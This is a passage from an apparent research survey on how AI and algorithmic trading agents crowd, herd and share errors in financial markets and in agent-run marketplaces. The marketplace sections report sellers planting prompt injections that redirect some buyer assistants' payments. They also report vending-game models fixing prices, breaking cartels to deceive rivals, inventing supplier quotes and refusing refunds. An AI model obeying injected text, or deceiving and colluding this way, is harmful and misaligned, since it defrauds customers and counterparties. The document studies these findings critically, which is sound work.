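Khandani and Lo call their explanation the "unwind hypothesis". A large fund or bank trading desk probably had to raise cash quickly, perhaps because of losses on mortgage investments, and closed a market-neutral portfolio. It sold the shares it owned, which lowered their prices, and bought back the shares it had sold short, which raised their prices. Any fund with the same positions lost money on both sides. Some of these funds then cut their own positions, causing further losses and missing part of Friday's recovery.

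Crowding had made the funds vulnerable in two ways. Funds that used similar methods had chosen many of the same shares, so one fund's sales could reduce the value of the others' holdings. Agents built on a shared language model might overlap for a similar reason. Competition had also reduced the strategy's profits, and funds had borrowed more to maintain their returns. In the earlier example, a fund whose strategy now returns 2% instead of 5% must invest $2.50 for every dollar of its own to earn as much as before, even if borrowing is free. A 4% loss on its investments then costs it 10% of its own money. The borrowing also adds to the capital in the strategy, which lowers the return further.

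The Friday reversal supports the hypothesis, because prices would have been less likely to recover if real news about the companies had caused the losses. In a later paper, *What happened to the quants in August 2007? Evidence from factors and transactions data*, Khandani and Lo used transaction records to trace the sales to two bursts, one on 1 August between 10:45 and 11:30 a.m. and another on 6 August from the opening until 1 p.m. They also simulated a market-making strategy that bought shares that had just fallen and sold shares that had just risen. The strategy was profitable before and after that week but lost heavily during it, and they inferred that firms had begun withdrawing money from market making on 8 August.

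All of this evidence is indirect. The researchers couldn't see any fund's positions, so nobody outside the industry knows who sold first or why, and both papers call their hypotheses tentative. The researchers wrote in the first paper that some professionals already knew the answer, but in the second they doubted that even those people had fully understood what happened.

Before that week, the funds had probably been good for the market. Buying shares that others are selling in a hurry supplies liquidity and steadies prices, and Khandani and Lo suggest that the growth of such trading may explain why US shares had become less volatile over the previous decade. The strategy was therefore not an exploitative niche by the definition used here. Competition had reduced its profits, in line with the standard argument, but many funds were still using it when one of them had to exit quickly.

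### Price spikes too fast for people

The events of August 2007 unfolded over days. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), Neil Johnson and colleagues looked for signs of crowding in price moves lasting less than 1.5 seconds. They counted a spike or crash when a US share's price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction within that time, by more than 0.8% in total. They found 18,520 such events between January 2006 and February 2011, or roughly 14 per trading day across the market.

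Johnson and colleagues argued that a new ecology of algorithms had appeared at speeds too fast for people to react. In their model, many algorithms have few useful strategies to choose from at those speeds, so large groups crowd into the same one and send orders in the same direction.

Golub, Keane and Poon had offered a simpler explanation in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012). They studied the four most volatile months of the same period and attributed the crashes mainly to intermarket sweep orders. US rules normally stop an exchange from trading at a worse price than the best one displayed elsewhere. A trader who sends a sweep order takes responsibility for trading against those better prices, so the exchange can fill the order immediately from its own book. The rules protect only the best price on each exchange, so a large sweep order can be filled at many worse prices,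 producing a string of trades in the same direction.

The second explanation seems better for many of the events, because a single impatient trader could produce all ten price movements. But it doesn't explain why so few shares were waiting at the next prices. Crowding among market makers could be part of the reason, though the count alone isn't enough to tell. Scholl and colleagues point out that studying a real market's ecology requires records of who traded with whom, which few researchers can get.

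### An arbitrageur, a manipulator and a herd-follower

Researchers can avoid the problem of identity by training the agents themselves. In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (October 2026), Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues trained three types of reinforcement-learning agent on nearly two years of hourly prices for three cryptocurrencies. Each agent could invest none, half or all of its money, and was rewarded for risk-adjusted profit. The "rational arbitrageur" had extra penalties for volatility and frequent trading. The "manipulator" received a bonus for trading often, and the "herd-follower" received one for investing when the price had been rising.

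The herd-followers had the most frequent periods of heavy loss, but these were also the shortest, while the manipulators had the fewest such periods and the longest. The arbitrageurs had the steadiest returns for the risk they took, in the cases where they traded. The researchers suggest, based on these results, that regulators should target particular behaviours instead of limiting volatility in general.

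However, the agents never traded with each other. Aldridge and colleagues trained each one separately on past prices that its trades couldn't change, so even the manipulator couldn't influence the market. The losses they measured were each agent's own, and the study therefore has no evidence on crowding. Its evidence on individual agents is also thin. The methods section describes averages over five training runs, but the results came from one run per configuration, which the researchers judged partly by eye. Two of the arbitrageurs learned to hold nothing.

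*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, 2026) followed in November with a mathematical model in which the agents do affect one another. Suppose news moves the price up or down each period with a standard deviation of 1%. In one market, herd-followers push the price a further 1% in the direction of its last move. After a fall, the price rises only if the news is better than +1%, which has a 16% chance, so a run of falls lasts 6.3 periods on average. In a second market, traders push the price 1% against its last move, and the average run lasts 1.2 periods. Volatility is about 1.4% in both markets, so someone watching only volatility couldn't tell them apart.

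The model also explains why the October results were misleading about herds. A herd-follower sells half of a full investment after each fall, so after two falls it has nothing invested and can lose no more, but its sales prolong the fall for everyone else.

Aldridge then added profit-seeking traders who could join the herd, trade against it or stay out. Trading against it always lost money. Joining it became more profitable as more traders joined, the opposite of the first example in this section. Before fees, a trader earned 0.185 by joining alone and 0.216 by joining along with everyone else, in units where the standard deviation of news is 1. With a fee of 0.2, the outcome depended on how many traders joined at the start. When 15% did, almost all learned to stay out. When 40% did, nearly all learned to join, and the average run of falls lengthened from 2.6 periods with the herd alone to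 3.6.

Market makers could counter this because they earn a spread for taking the other side. But when the capital joining the herd rose above 0.51 in the model's units, all the market makers became unprofitable and left, and they returned only after it fell below 0.21. Such a market could look liquid until shortly before its liquidity disappeared, and a small reduction in crowding wouldn't restore it.

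The tipping point is less robust than the theorems imply. It exists only for fees between 0.185 and 0.216, and it depends on the assumption that orders trade, on average, halfway through the price movement they cause, so the traders' own price impact cancels out. In Farmer's model, everyone pays the price after the movement. With that rule and Aldridge's other numbers, joining the herd would earn a trader about 0.07 before fees if no one else joined but lose about 0.42 if everyone did, so crowding would again limit itself. In Aldridge's model, the herd-followers also never learn or run out of money, and nobody knows what the asset is worth. In the real cryptocurrency prices, Aldridge found no significant sign of either herding or its opposite from one hour to the next.

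## Why agents built on language models act alike

The funds that sold together in August 2007 had chosen similar positions separately. Agents built on language models may have more in common, because many run on the same few models, and different models have learned from much of the same text. A market can usually absorb traders' mistakes, but only if the mistakes differ. If one trader overvalues a share and another undervalues it, their orders roughly cancel, and the average mistake shrinks as more traders join.

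### Why the average error stops shrinking

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) splits each agent's trade into two parts. One part responds to the gap between the asset's price and its value, and pushes the price towards that value. The other part, loosely the agent's error, is whatever the gap doesn't explain, such as a reaction to a recent trend or an analyst's opinion.

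Suppose there are N agents, each agent's error has variance σ², and any two agents' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the total error includes N individual variances of σ². It also includes a covariance of ρσ² for each agent paired with each of the others, which makes N(N − 1) covariances. Averaging divides the total error by N and therefore its variance by N²:

variance of the average error = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

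The term (1 − ρ)σ²/N shrinks towards zero as agents join. The term ρσ² doesn't depend on N, so adding agents can't bring the total below it.

Ross and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48.

| Number of agents | Variance if errors were independent | Variance with the estimated correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
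| 2 | 0.0105 | 0.0155 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |

Averaging a hundred of these agents therefore reduces error only about as much as averaging two independent ones. The typical size of the average error (the square root of its variance) falls from 0.145 for one agent to 0.10 for a hundred. If the errors were independent, it would fall to less than 0.015.

The researchers tested the formula on groups of two to eight models, so the result for 100 agents is an extrapolation. The "correlated errors" can also include behaviour that may be sensible, such as two models both buying after a favourable analyst report.

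### Similar models with good and bad information

The estimates come from an experiment in which seven language models each responded to 64 trading scenarios. The scenarios differed in the gap between price and value, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' views. The researchers averaged five answers from each model to each scenario, removed the effect of the price gap, and measured how similar the remainders were for every pair of models.

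Pairs of more capable models behaved more alike. The researchers ran a regression to predict each pair's similarity from the models' average capability and whether both came from the same company. It explained 47% of the variation in similarity when they measured capability by Elo ratings, which are based on people's comparisons of chatbots' answers, and 58% when they used MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Capability was a significant predictor in both cases, but coming from the same company was not.

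This evidence is weaker than it looks. The reported p-values of 0.001 or less assume that the 21 pairs of models are independent, but each of the seven models appears in six pairs, so one unusual model can affect six of the 21 data points. Less capable models may also answer more erratically, which would lower their correlation with every other model even if they had the same underlying tendencies.

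Also, the regression shows only that ρ rises with capability. Better models make the market riskier only if the floor, ρσ², rises, and it may not, because better models may make smaller errors. If ρ doubled from 0.3 to 0.6 while σ² fell from 0.03 to 0.01, the floor would drop from 0.009 to 0.006.

In a second experiment, agents traded a single asset in a simulated market with a market maker and noise traders. Each run lasted 100 rounds, and the asset's value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The agents saw a noisy estimate of this value. The researchers tested three models separately, with five random seeds for each condition.

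Prices followed the asset's value more closely as language-model agents replaced noise traders. When all the traders were language-model agents, the average gap between price and value was 1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, left the largest gap because it traded most cautiously in response to a gap of a given size. Acting alike helped this market because the agents were all pushing the price toward the asset's value.

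In each round of the third experiment, every agent received the same eight comments about the market. When the comments were mixed and generic, prices still followed value well. In the other version, agents read in all eight comments that the value estimate was 25–30% too high and that they should trade on a lower figure. With only language-model agents trading, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders alone. Each condition had three seeds.

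If the asset's value has just risen to 120 while the price is still 100, an agent that marks the estimate down by 27.5% concludes that the asset is worth 87, so it sells when it should buy. Every order pushed the price towards the true value when the comments were neutral, but only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did when the comments were false.

Since the false comments included an instruction, this partly tests whether agents obey text that someone else has inserted. It is also better evidence about the effect of shared information than of shared models, because each market used a single model, and a comment that misleads every model would create the same correlation in a market with several models.

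### Agents that don't follow the crowd

Other researchers have found that language models are less likely than people to herd. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) used language models to repeat a laboratory experiment originally run with 32 finance professionals in London. The asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees what earlier traders did, and then buys, sells or passes. A trader herds when it follows the majority of earlier trades regardless of its own signal.

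Hansen and Lee averaged the results of four models. In the simplest version, the models fully followed their own signals in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. In another version, the market maker didn't know whether any news had arrived, so prices adjusted slowly and following earlier traders could be profitable. The models followed their own signals in 97% of these decisions, compared with 51% for the professionals. They never herded, though herding would have been the better choice more than a third of the time.

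The models' explanations suggest that they often did not learn from other traders. In nearly two-thirds of them, the model valued the asset from its own signal alone, at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. One agent was willing to buy at 15.52 despite a bad signal, because the price was below 30. It ignored the four sales that had pushed the price down, which were evidence that the asset was worthless. When a revised prompt told the agents when herding was optimal, they herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency.

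These results are compatible with correlated errors. An agent that herds ignores its own information and copies others, but agents that never see one another can still make the same error if they read the same information in the same way. Hansen and Lee's agents had separate signals, which protected the group from such shared errors. If five agents each receive an independent signal that is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time, but if all five rely on the same report, and it is right 70% of the time, the majority is also right only 70% of the time.

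Hansen and Lee also found a clear case of a shared error. Their original experiment used white for a good signal and blue for a bad one. When they used red for good and green for bad, reversing the usual Western association, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong. It bought after bad signals and sold after good ones, even though the instructions explained the colours. Adding more such agents to a market would not correct the error. The more advanced Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed about the same whatever the colours, so a better model can remove a shared error.

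### Why some experiments produce bubbles

Researchers disagree more directly about bubbles. In *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025), agents could hold cash that earned 5% a period or shares that paid a dividend of either 0.40 or 1.00. The average dividend is 0.70, so a share is worth 0.70 / 0.05 = 14. Human traders often bid the price far above that value in this kind of experiment.

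Prices in markets of 20 copies of one language model mostly stayed much closer to 14 than prices in human markets did. The typical gap between the price and 14 was about 0.7 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.9 with GPT-4o and 5 with GPT-3.5, compared with about 21 for the average price across 19 human markets. However, Grok-2 agents produced a small bubble and crash, and Gemini 1.5 Pro agents traded well below 14 for a time. When the researchers mixed six models in one market, one of three runs produced a bubble, though its peak was lower than in the human markets.

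Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, found much larger bubbles. Their agents forecast prices instead of trading, and the forecasts determined the price:

price = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05

Here 3 is the average dividend and 1.05 is 1 plus the 5% interest rate. The asset is worth 3 / 0.05 = 60. The agents knew the dividend and the interest rate but not the formula, and they earned points for accurate forecasts.

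If every agent keeps forecasting 100, the price is 98.10. The agents are wrong about the asset's value but nearly right about its price, so each earns about 1,204 of a possible 1,300 points. An agent that knows the value can do worse. If five agents forecast 75 and one forecasts 60, the asset's actual value, the price is 71.90. The five earn about 1,046 points each, and the sixth earns none.

Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models in markets of six identical agents. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the asset's value of 60, for at least three periods. Four models produced bubbles in every run, and another did in 40% of runs. Five of six human groups had produced bubbles. Prices stayed at or very near 60 in the markets run with GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash. The other seven models formed no bubbles, but most of their agents made biased forecasts.

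The researchers suggest that bubbles came mainly from moderately capable models, which could extrapolate an accelerating trend but didn't settle on the asset's value. One of these models, Qwen3-14B, stopped producing bubbles with its reasoning turned off.

| Study | What agents knew about the asset's value | What agents did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Lee | A private signal, right 70% of the time | Traded in turn | Little or no herding |
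| Henning and colleagues | Dividends, interest and a final payment of 14 a share | Traded for profit | Mostly small price errors |
| Saxena and colleagues | Dividends and interest | Forecast the price | Large bubbles with five of 15 models |
| Ross and colleagues | A noisy estimate, sometimes with shared false comments | Traded at the same time | Accurate prices, except with false comments |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from what the agents were told and what earned them money. Henning told agents in the prompt that each share would convert to 14 at the end, and warned them about paying more than that. Saxena's market had no final payment, and agreeing with the crowd was often the best way to earn points. This difference can help explain why Henning's agents stayed closer to the true value than many of Saxena's. Henning's prompt can't explain why people and language models differed,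 because the human traders had matching instructions and still produced large bubbles.

The choice of models also matters, because results varied widely between models within each study. Henning's and Saxena's studies had no model in common, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the models from that of the market design.

Markets with several models were harder to predict. Saxena and colleagues put six different models in one market. Only two of the six formed bubbles when they traded solely with copies of themselves. A bubble appeared in 26 of the 50 mixed-market runs. Some runs were calm in the first half and unstable in the second.

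The agents acted alike partly because they adapted to one another. When one Gemini 3 Flash agent joined five Qwen3-14B agents, it first forecast 60, then began following the trend and predicting the others' forecasts. It averaged about 536 points a period, compared with 388 for the Qwen agents, and the bubbles rose and collapsed faster than with six Qwen agents. A GPT-5 Mini agent in the same position adapted more cautiously, averaged only 320 points, and slowed the bubbles. A capable agent may therefore know an asset's value and still profit from pushing the price further from it.

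### Two ways to cause a run on a fund

In a run on a fund, each investor has to guess what the others will do. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compares how Q-learning agents and copies of a language model, DeepSeek-R1, act in this situation. The fund has 50 investors, 30 of whom can withdraw. Withdrawing pays 1. To raise that 1 in cash, the fund must sell assets worth 1.25, and the investors who stay bear the loss. If nobody withdraws, staying pays 2θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the fund's investments are.

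When θ = 0.6, staying pays an investor 1.20 if the other 29 stay but only 0.79 if they withdraw, so each investor should do whatever it expects the others to do. Below θ = 0.5, withdrawing is always better, and above about 0.76, staying is always better. Both kinds of agent got these easy cases right.

For values of θ in between, the Q-learning agents coordinated almost perfectly. They all withdrew when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher. The language-model agents split, even though they had identical prompts and the model's randomness was set as low as possible. At θ = 0.55, some stayed, expecting everyone to choose the better outcome. Others withdrew because they expected the worst or assumed that the rest were equally likely to stay or withdraw.

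The types also reacted differently to the risk of default. The researchers changed the rules so that θ was the probability that the fund paid out at all, but kept the average payoff from staying the same. The language-model agents calculated this average and behaved almost exactly as before. The Q-learning agents withdrew far too often, and most kept withdrawing until θ reached about 0.85.

The cause is similar to the learning bias that made Q-learning traders too cautious in noisy markets. Suppose θ = 0.8 and nobody withdraws, so staying pays 2 in 80% of rounds and nothing in the 20% that end in default, an average of 1.60. With the study's learning rate of 0.1, each default cuts the agent's estimate for staying by 10%. Five defaults in a row lower the estimate from 1.60 to 0.94, below the certain payment of 1. This happens about once in 3,000 sequences of five rounds, but the agents trained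 for 500,000 rounds across 25 values of θ. Once an agent switches to withdrawing, it rarely corrects its estimate, and its withdrawals reduce what the others earn by staying.

When each language-model agent had its own private, slightly inaccurate signal of θ, they all reasoned alike and withdrew only if the signal was below a certain threshold. At θ = 0.55, 16 withdrew and 14 stayed, only because their signals differed. Their overall withdrawals closely matched the theory, whereas the Q-learning agents withdrew too much when the signals were less accurate.

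Copies of one model don't always act alike. In this study, they agreed when the problem suggested one way to solve it, and disagreed when the answer depended on an arbitrary guess about other investors. But the study used only one language model, and its agents made each decision once, without learning from earlier withdrawals.

### What makes automated advisers sell together

All these experiments gave agents one asset. An automated wealth manager holds many, and it usually has rules for cutting risk as well as a method for choosing shares. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulated such managers using 33 years of returns on 20 large US companies.

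Each simulated client has an agent that chooses shares, partly based on a view it has in common with other agents. Half of the agents also have a volatility target. If the target is 10% and estimated volatility rises from 10% to 20%, the agent halves its client's holdings. Thirty percent of agents halve holdings when the client has lost more than 15%. The agents check these rules daily and trade immediately.

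Kohli found that when agents managed 5% of the market, their trading caused a five-day price fall of more than 1.41% only 1% of the time. When they managed 15%, this threshold was 2.16%. Agents that reviewed their clients daily caused falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by agents with the same views that reviewed their clients monthly, on different days.

The main causes of the five-day fall were the agents' risk rules and the speed of trading. When agents share a view about individual companies, they buy some shares and sell others, so most of the money stays in the market. When volatility rises, their risk rules require them to sell everything at once. The table shows how much several remedies changed the fall, with 95% margins of error.

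| Remedy | Change in the five-day fall |
|---|---|
| Divide clients equally among ten AI providers | 0% (±5) |
| Raise the client-specific share of agents' views from 40% to 80% | +6% (±3) |
| Add large random errors to agents' views | +12% (±4) |
| Spread each trade over five days | −24% (±6) |
| Cap agents' total trading once it becomes heavy | −35% (±4) |
| Give agents different risk settings | −52% (±6) |
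| Combine slower trades, the cap and different risk settings | −63% (±4) |

Random errors made matters worse mainly because agents traded far more often. The combined remedy had no measurable cost to clients. A very strict cap alone worked nearly as well, but it restricted trading on 54% of days, compared with 0.7% for the combination.

The best remedy also depended on the rule. With volatility targets, different settings cut the fall by 65%, while slower trading cut it by 19%. With the rule of selling after losses, slower trading cut the fall by 34% and different settings had no clear effect. Volatility targets responded mostly to real market volatility, which slower trading couldn't change. Sales after losses came in large blocks, so spreading them out reduced the damage.

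Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by about 8.6 percentage points, and the combined remedy reduced this to 2.5 points, though with a wide margin of error. They did not deepen the 2008 crash, because they sold early and bought again before the market reached its lowest point.

These agents follow fixed equations and contain no language model. Kohli took the correlation between their views from Ross and colleagues, so the simulation isn't independent evidence that language models produce similar views. The finding that shared views hardly affect the whole market also depends on the assumption that views only modestly change a client's normal portfolio. If every client of a popular model were advised to sell all their shares, shared views would affect the whole market a great deal. The simulation also leaves out traders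 who might buy what the agents are selling, or sell ahead of them.

### Whether using different models would help

Making agents use different models may do little to stop them from acting alike. If the models' errors are correlated, the formula for the average error includes a common part that remains even when the agents are divided among more companies.

In September 2026, one provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use. Kohli estimated that at this share, with 40% of the variation in agents' views specific to the client, the agents' views were worth about two independent opinions, however many clients there were. If a very large number of providers had equal shares, this would rise only to about 3.5.

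Diversity helps much more when only one provider fails. In Kohli's simulation, the market fell by 1.05% when a false signal reached the agents of a provider with 80% of clients, but by only 0.19% when it reached the agents of one of ten equal providers. When the signal reached all providers' agents, the market fell by more than 1.2% under both arrangements. Using different models therefore protects against a compromised model or one model's misreading of the news, but not against a false report that misleads all of them.

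Kohli also recommends diversity to counter crowding in individual shares. The evidence is better for making advice more personal than for adding providers. Among agents with strong views, more personal advice reduced price distortions between shares by 15% (±5), while spreading clients across ten providers reduced them by 5% (±3). Among agents with weaker views, adding providers had no clear effect.

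Mixing models made no significant difference on average to collusion in Lee's pricing markets, and it can have side effects. The six-model market in *Machine Spirits* was unstable in about half of its runs. Ross and colleagues also point out that each firm has an incentive to choose the most capable model, even if the market would be safer with more variety. They recommend testing how similarly models behave as a group. This would be more useful than counting providers, because two companies can sell models that make the same mistakes.

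Central banks are preparing a test closer to real portfolio management. In *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank will compare portfolio managers built on language models with managers that follow fixed rules in the same simulated market. They will also look for conditions that make the managers' decisions more or less alike. In June 2026 BIS listed the project as ongoing, and its description reported no findings.

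## AI agents in marketplaces for goods, services and bets

Shares in a company are interchangeable, so a trader can compare offers by price alone. Someone who wants dinner or a new roof also has to find sellers, ask what they provide and decide whether to believe the answers. AI agents can do this work for buyers and sellers, and each step gives one side a chance to exploit the other. Most of the evidence comes from simulations. Companies have also let agents run small businesses with real money, but there is very little data on live markets where agents trade with one another.

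### A simulated market for restaurants and contractors

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft, built a simulated market in which each customer has an assistant agent and each business has a service agent, all run by language models. The assistant searches a directory, messages businesses, receives offers and pays for the one it accepts. A typical customer wants a plate of flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The assistant has to ask about prices and amenities because the directory doesn't list them. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

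The researchers scored each purchase as follows:

customer's gain = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase includes every item and amenity the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. Value is twice the average price of the items. If flautas cost $11 on average, the right meal is worth $22, so buying it for $10 is a gain of $12. If the customer asked for live music, paying $8 at a restaurant without it is a loss of $8.

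When the market gave each assistant the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash brought customers' total gain very close to the highest possible. Assistants that had to search for themselves did worse. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see.

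### The advantage of replying first

The assistants usually bought from whichever business made the first offer. First offers won 60% to 100% of purchases, depending on the model and the type of business, while third offers often won almost none. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage, but when hiring contractors, GPT-4.1 chose the first offer only 4.5 times as often as the third (60% versus 13.3%). A business's position in the search results had little effect on the stronger models' choices.

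It is less clear how much this harmed the customers. The test of search position used three identical businesses, and the test of reply order seems to have used the same ones. If the offers were equally good, accepting the first did no harm. The result would then show that assistants don't wait for other offers, but not how much better a later offer would have to be to make them wait. The losses from longer search results are better evidence of harm, because the businesses in that test differed. Bansal and colleagues suspect that early acceptance contributed to these losses, but they didn't test this separately.

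If real assistants behave this way, sellers will earn more from speed than from quality or low prices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two restaurants can each make the same meal for $8. One replies instantly and charges $14, and the other takes a few seconds and charges $10. Of 100 assistants, 90 take the first offer and 10 compare prices and buy the cheaper meal. The fast restaurant earns 90 × $6 = $540 and the slow one earns 10 × $2 = $20. Together, the fast restaurant's customers pay $360 more than they needed to.

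The slow restaurant gains nothing by cutting its price to $9, because it already has every customer whose assistant compares prices. If it matched its rival's speed and price, each would earn about $300, so the slow restaurant could spend up to $280 on faster replies without ending up worse off than before.

The outcome resembles the speed races on stock exchanges, but the cause is different. An exchange has to process one message first, whereas assistants in this marketplace are free to wait. The remedy could still resemble a batch auction, with the marketplace holding all offers for a few seconds and then showing them together in random order. Replying sooner within that time would then bring no advantage.

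### Sellers that mislead the assistant

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether businesses could win customers by putting false claims in their descriptions. Some were familiar from human advertising, such as fake awards, invented reviews and warnings of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others were prompt injections, text disguised as instructions to the model. One told assistants they must always choose a particular restaurant, and a stronger version claimed its competitors were under investigation.

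These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, although the stronger injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. With GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B, injections often redirected every payment to the dishonest business. The two small models also paid more to businesses with fake awards and reviews.

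The experiment shows that this niche exists for some buyers, but not that a seller's agent would find it, because the researchers wrote the false claims themselves. The sellers also couldn't learn from past sales. A seller that could repeatedly revise its description and check its orders might find effective wording by trial and error, without any plan to deceive. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and the best of them already resisted nearly everything, so the problem may last longest among customers who use cheap, weak assistants.

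### Auctions in which agents hold out for another cent

In 1962 the economist Vernon Smith showed that people trading in a double auction soon settle near the competitive price, even though each knows only what the good is worth to them. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak et al., 2026) repeated the experiment with language models. The eleven buyers' maximum prices ranged from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of $0.25, as did the eleven sellers' minimum prices. The competitive price is $2, at which six pairs can trade. The best set of trades yields total gains of $7.50 a round.

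Each experiment had five rounds, and the researchers ran it ten times with each model. In the table, price spread is the typical distance of trade prices from $2, as a percentage of $2.

| Traders | Price spread, round 1 | Price spread, round 5 | Trades, round 5 | Share of possible gains, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's human subjects | 11.8% | 3.5% | 6 | Not given |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6% | 11.7% | 6.2 | 91% |
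| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 28.1% | 4.1 | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 15.6% | 3.5 | 67% |

All the models did worse than people, and the smallest model came closest. GPT-5.4's worst round produced $2.70 in gains, 36% of what was possible.

The agents lost these gains by bargaining too slowly, usually improving on the best offer by a single cent. If the highest bid is $1.50 and the lowest offer to sell is $2.50, closing the gap a cent at a time takes about 100 steps, and all the agents shared at most 300 turns per round. A buyer with a maximum of $3.25 could have bought at $2.50 immediately and gained $0.75. GPT-5.4 agents nearly always waited until the gap had almost closed, so rounds often ended before they traded. GPT-5.4 mini's market worked better partly because its buyers were willing to make larger jumps.

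The limit on turns explains some of this. The agents were told there was a limit but apparently not how large it was, so they couldn't easily judge the risk of waiting. Struski and colleagues accept that longer rounds might produce more trades, but argue that a slow market is still inefficient. Their results cover three models in one market design, so they can't show that smaller models are better traders in general.

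These agents took too long to accept an offer, whereas the Magentic assistants accepted too quickly. The difference probably comes from their tasks as well as the models. The auction agents had instructions to trade at the best possible price but no guidance on how to weigh a better price against the risk of not trading, while the Magentic assistants had a request to satisfy.

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal and colleagues treated high prices and one-cent undercutting as signs that sellers were colluding. Struski and colleagues found one-cent steps in all their markets and prices above $2 in some, even though the agents' instructions gave them no reason to cooperate. A high price therefore can't prove collusion unless researchers first measure how the same model behaves when it isn't colluding.

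### Competing vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses, gives agents much more freedom in *Vending-Bench 2*. A model starts with $500 and tries to earn as much as possible from a simulated vending machine over one simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and answers complaints. Its score is its final bank balance, which does not measure what its suppliers and customers lose.

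In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade goods and send money, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. In the July 2026 games, the models knew that their rivals were AI agents, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran each machine.

The companies' models have repeatedly tried to fix prices in these games. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, and that it sent rivals to expensive suppliers and later denied doing so. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to propose price-fixing in the Arena. The model also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could control the competitor's prices.

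In the July games, GPT-5.6 Sol organized a cartel and then broke it. All the models were buying drinks at $1.50, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece, 2026, citing a TechCrunch article). If three machines had each sold 20 bottles a day at the agreed price, each would have earned $13 a day. If all 60 customers had then chosen the cheapest machine, GPT-5.6 Sol would have earned $38.40. Unlike the pricing agents that learned to keep prices high without communicating, these models made an explicit agreement, and GPT-5.6 Sol used it to mislead its rivals.

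Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports the newest Arena results, from September. None of the three models colluded in four games, but all three deceived suppliers in the Arena or in games they played alone. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made up the number.

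| Model | Price agreements | Other reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Considered collusion about 30 times and rejected it | Invented past prices to get discounts; refused refunds |
| GPT-6 Sol | None | Invented a supplier's quote; kept goods it had not paid for; sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
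| Grok 4.7 | None | Lied to suppliers and rivals; hid duplicate deliveries; refused most refunds |

In one case Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told another supplier that it paid $1.00, and that supplier matched the invented price. A lie like this moves money from one business to another, which alone doesn't make it an exploitative niche. It becomes one if suppliers learn to distrust every quote, because honest buyers then lose a way to prove that they have a better offer. The simulated year doesn't test whether that would happen.

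High profits did not require dishonesty. GPT-6 Astra had the best average balance when playing alone, $15,515, and Andon Labs says it never lied. Opus 5.5 lied and made $9,235, less than its predecessor. In the Arena, GPT-6 Sol earned the most, averaging $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. There were too few games, and the models were too different, to tell from the scores how much any one tactic earned.

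Financial pressure may matter as well as the goal. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) simulated an economy of small agent-run businesses, many of which went bankrupt. Agents chose different tools when their businesses were losing money, and the options for recovering the losses were often harmful, such as dealing on the dark web. As with Byrd's spoofing agent, the researchers had made these options available.

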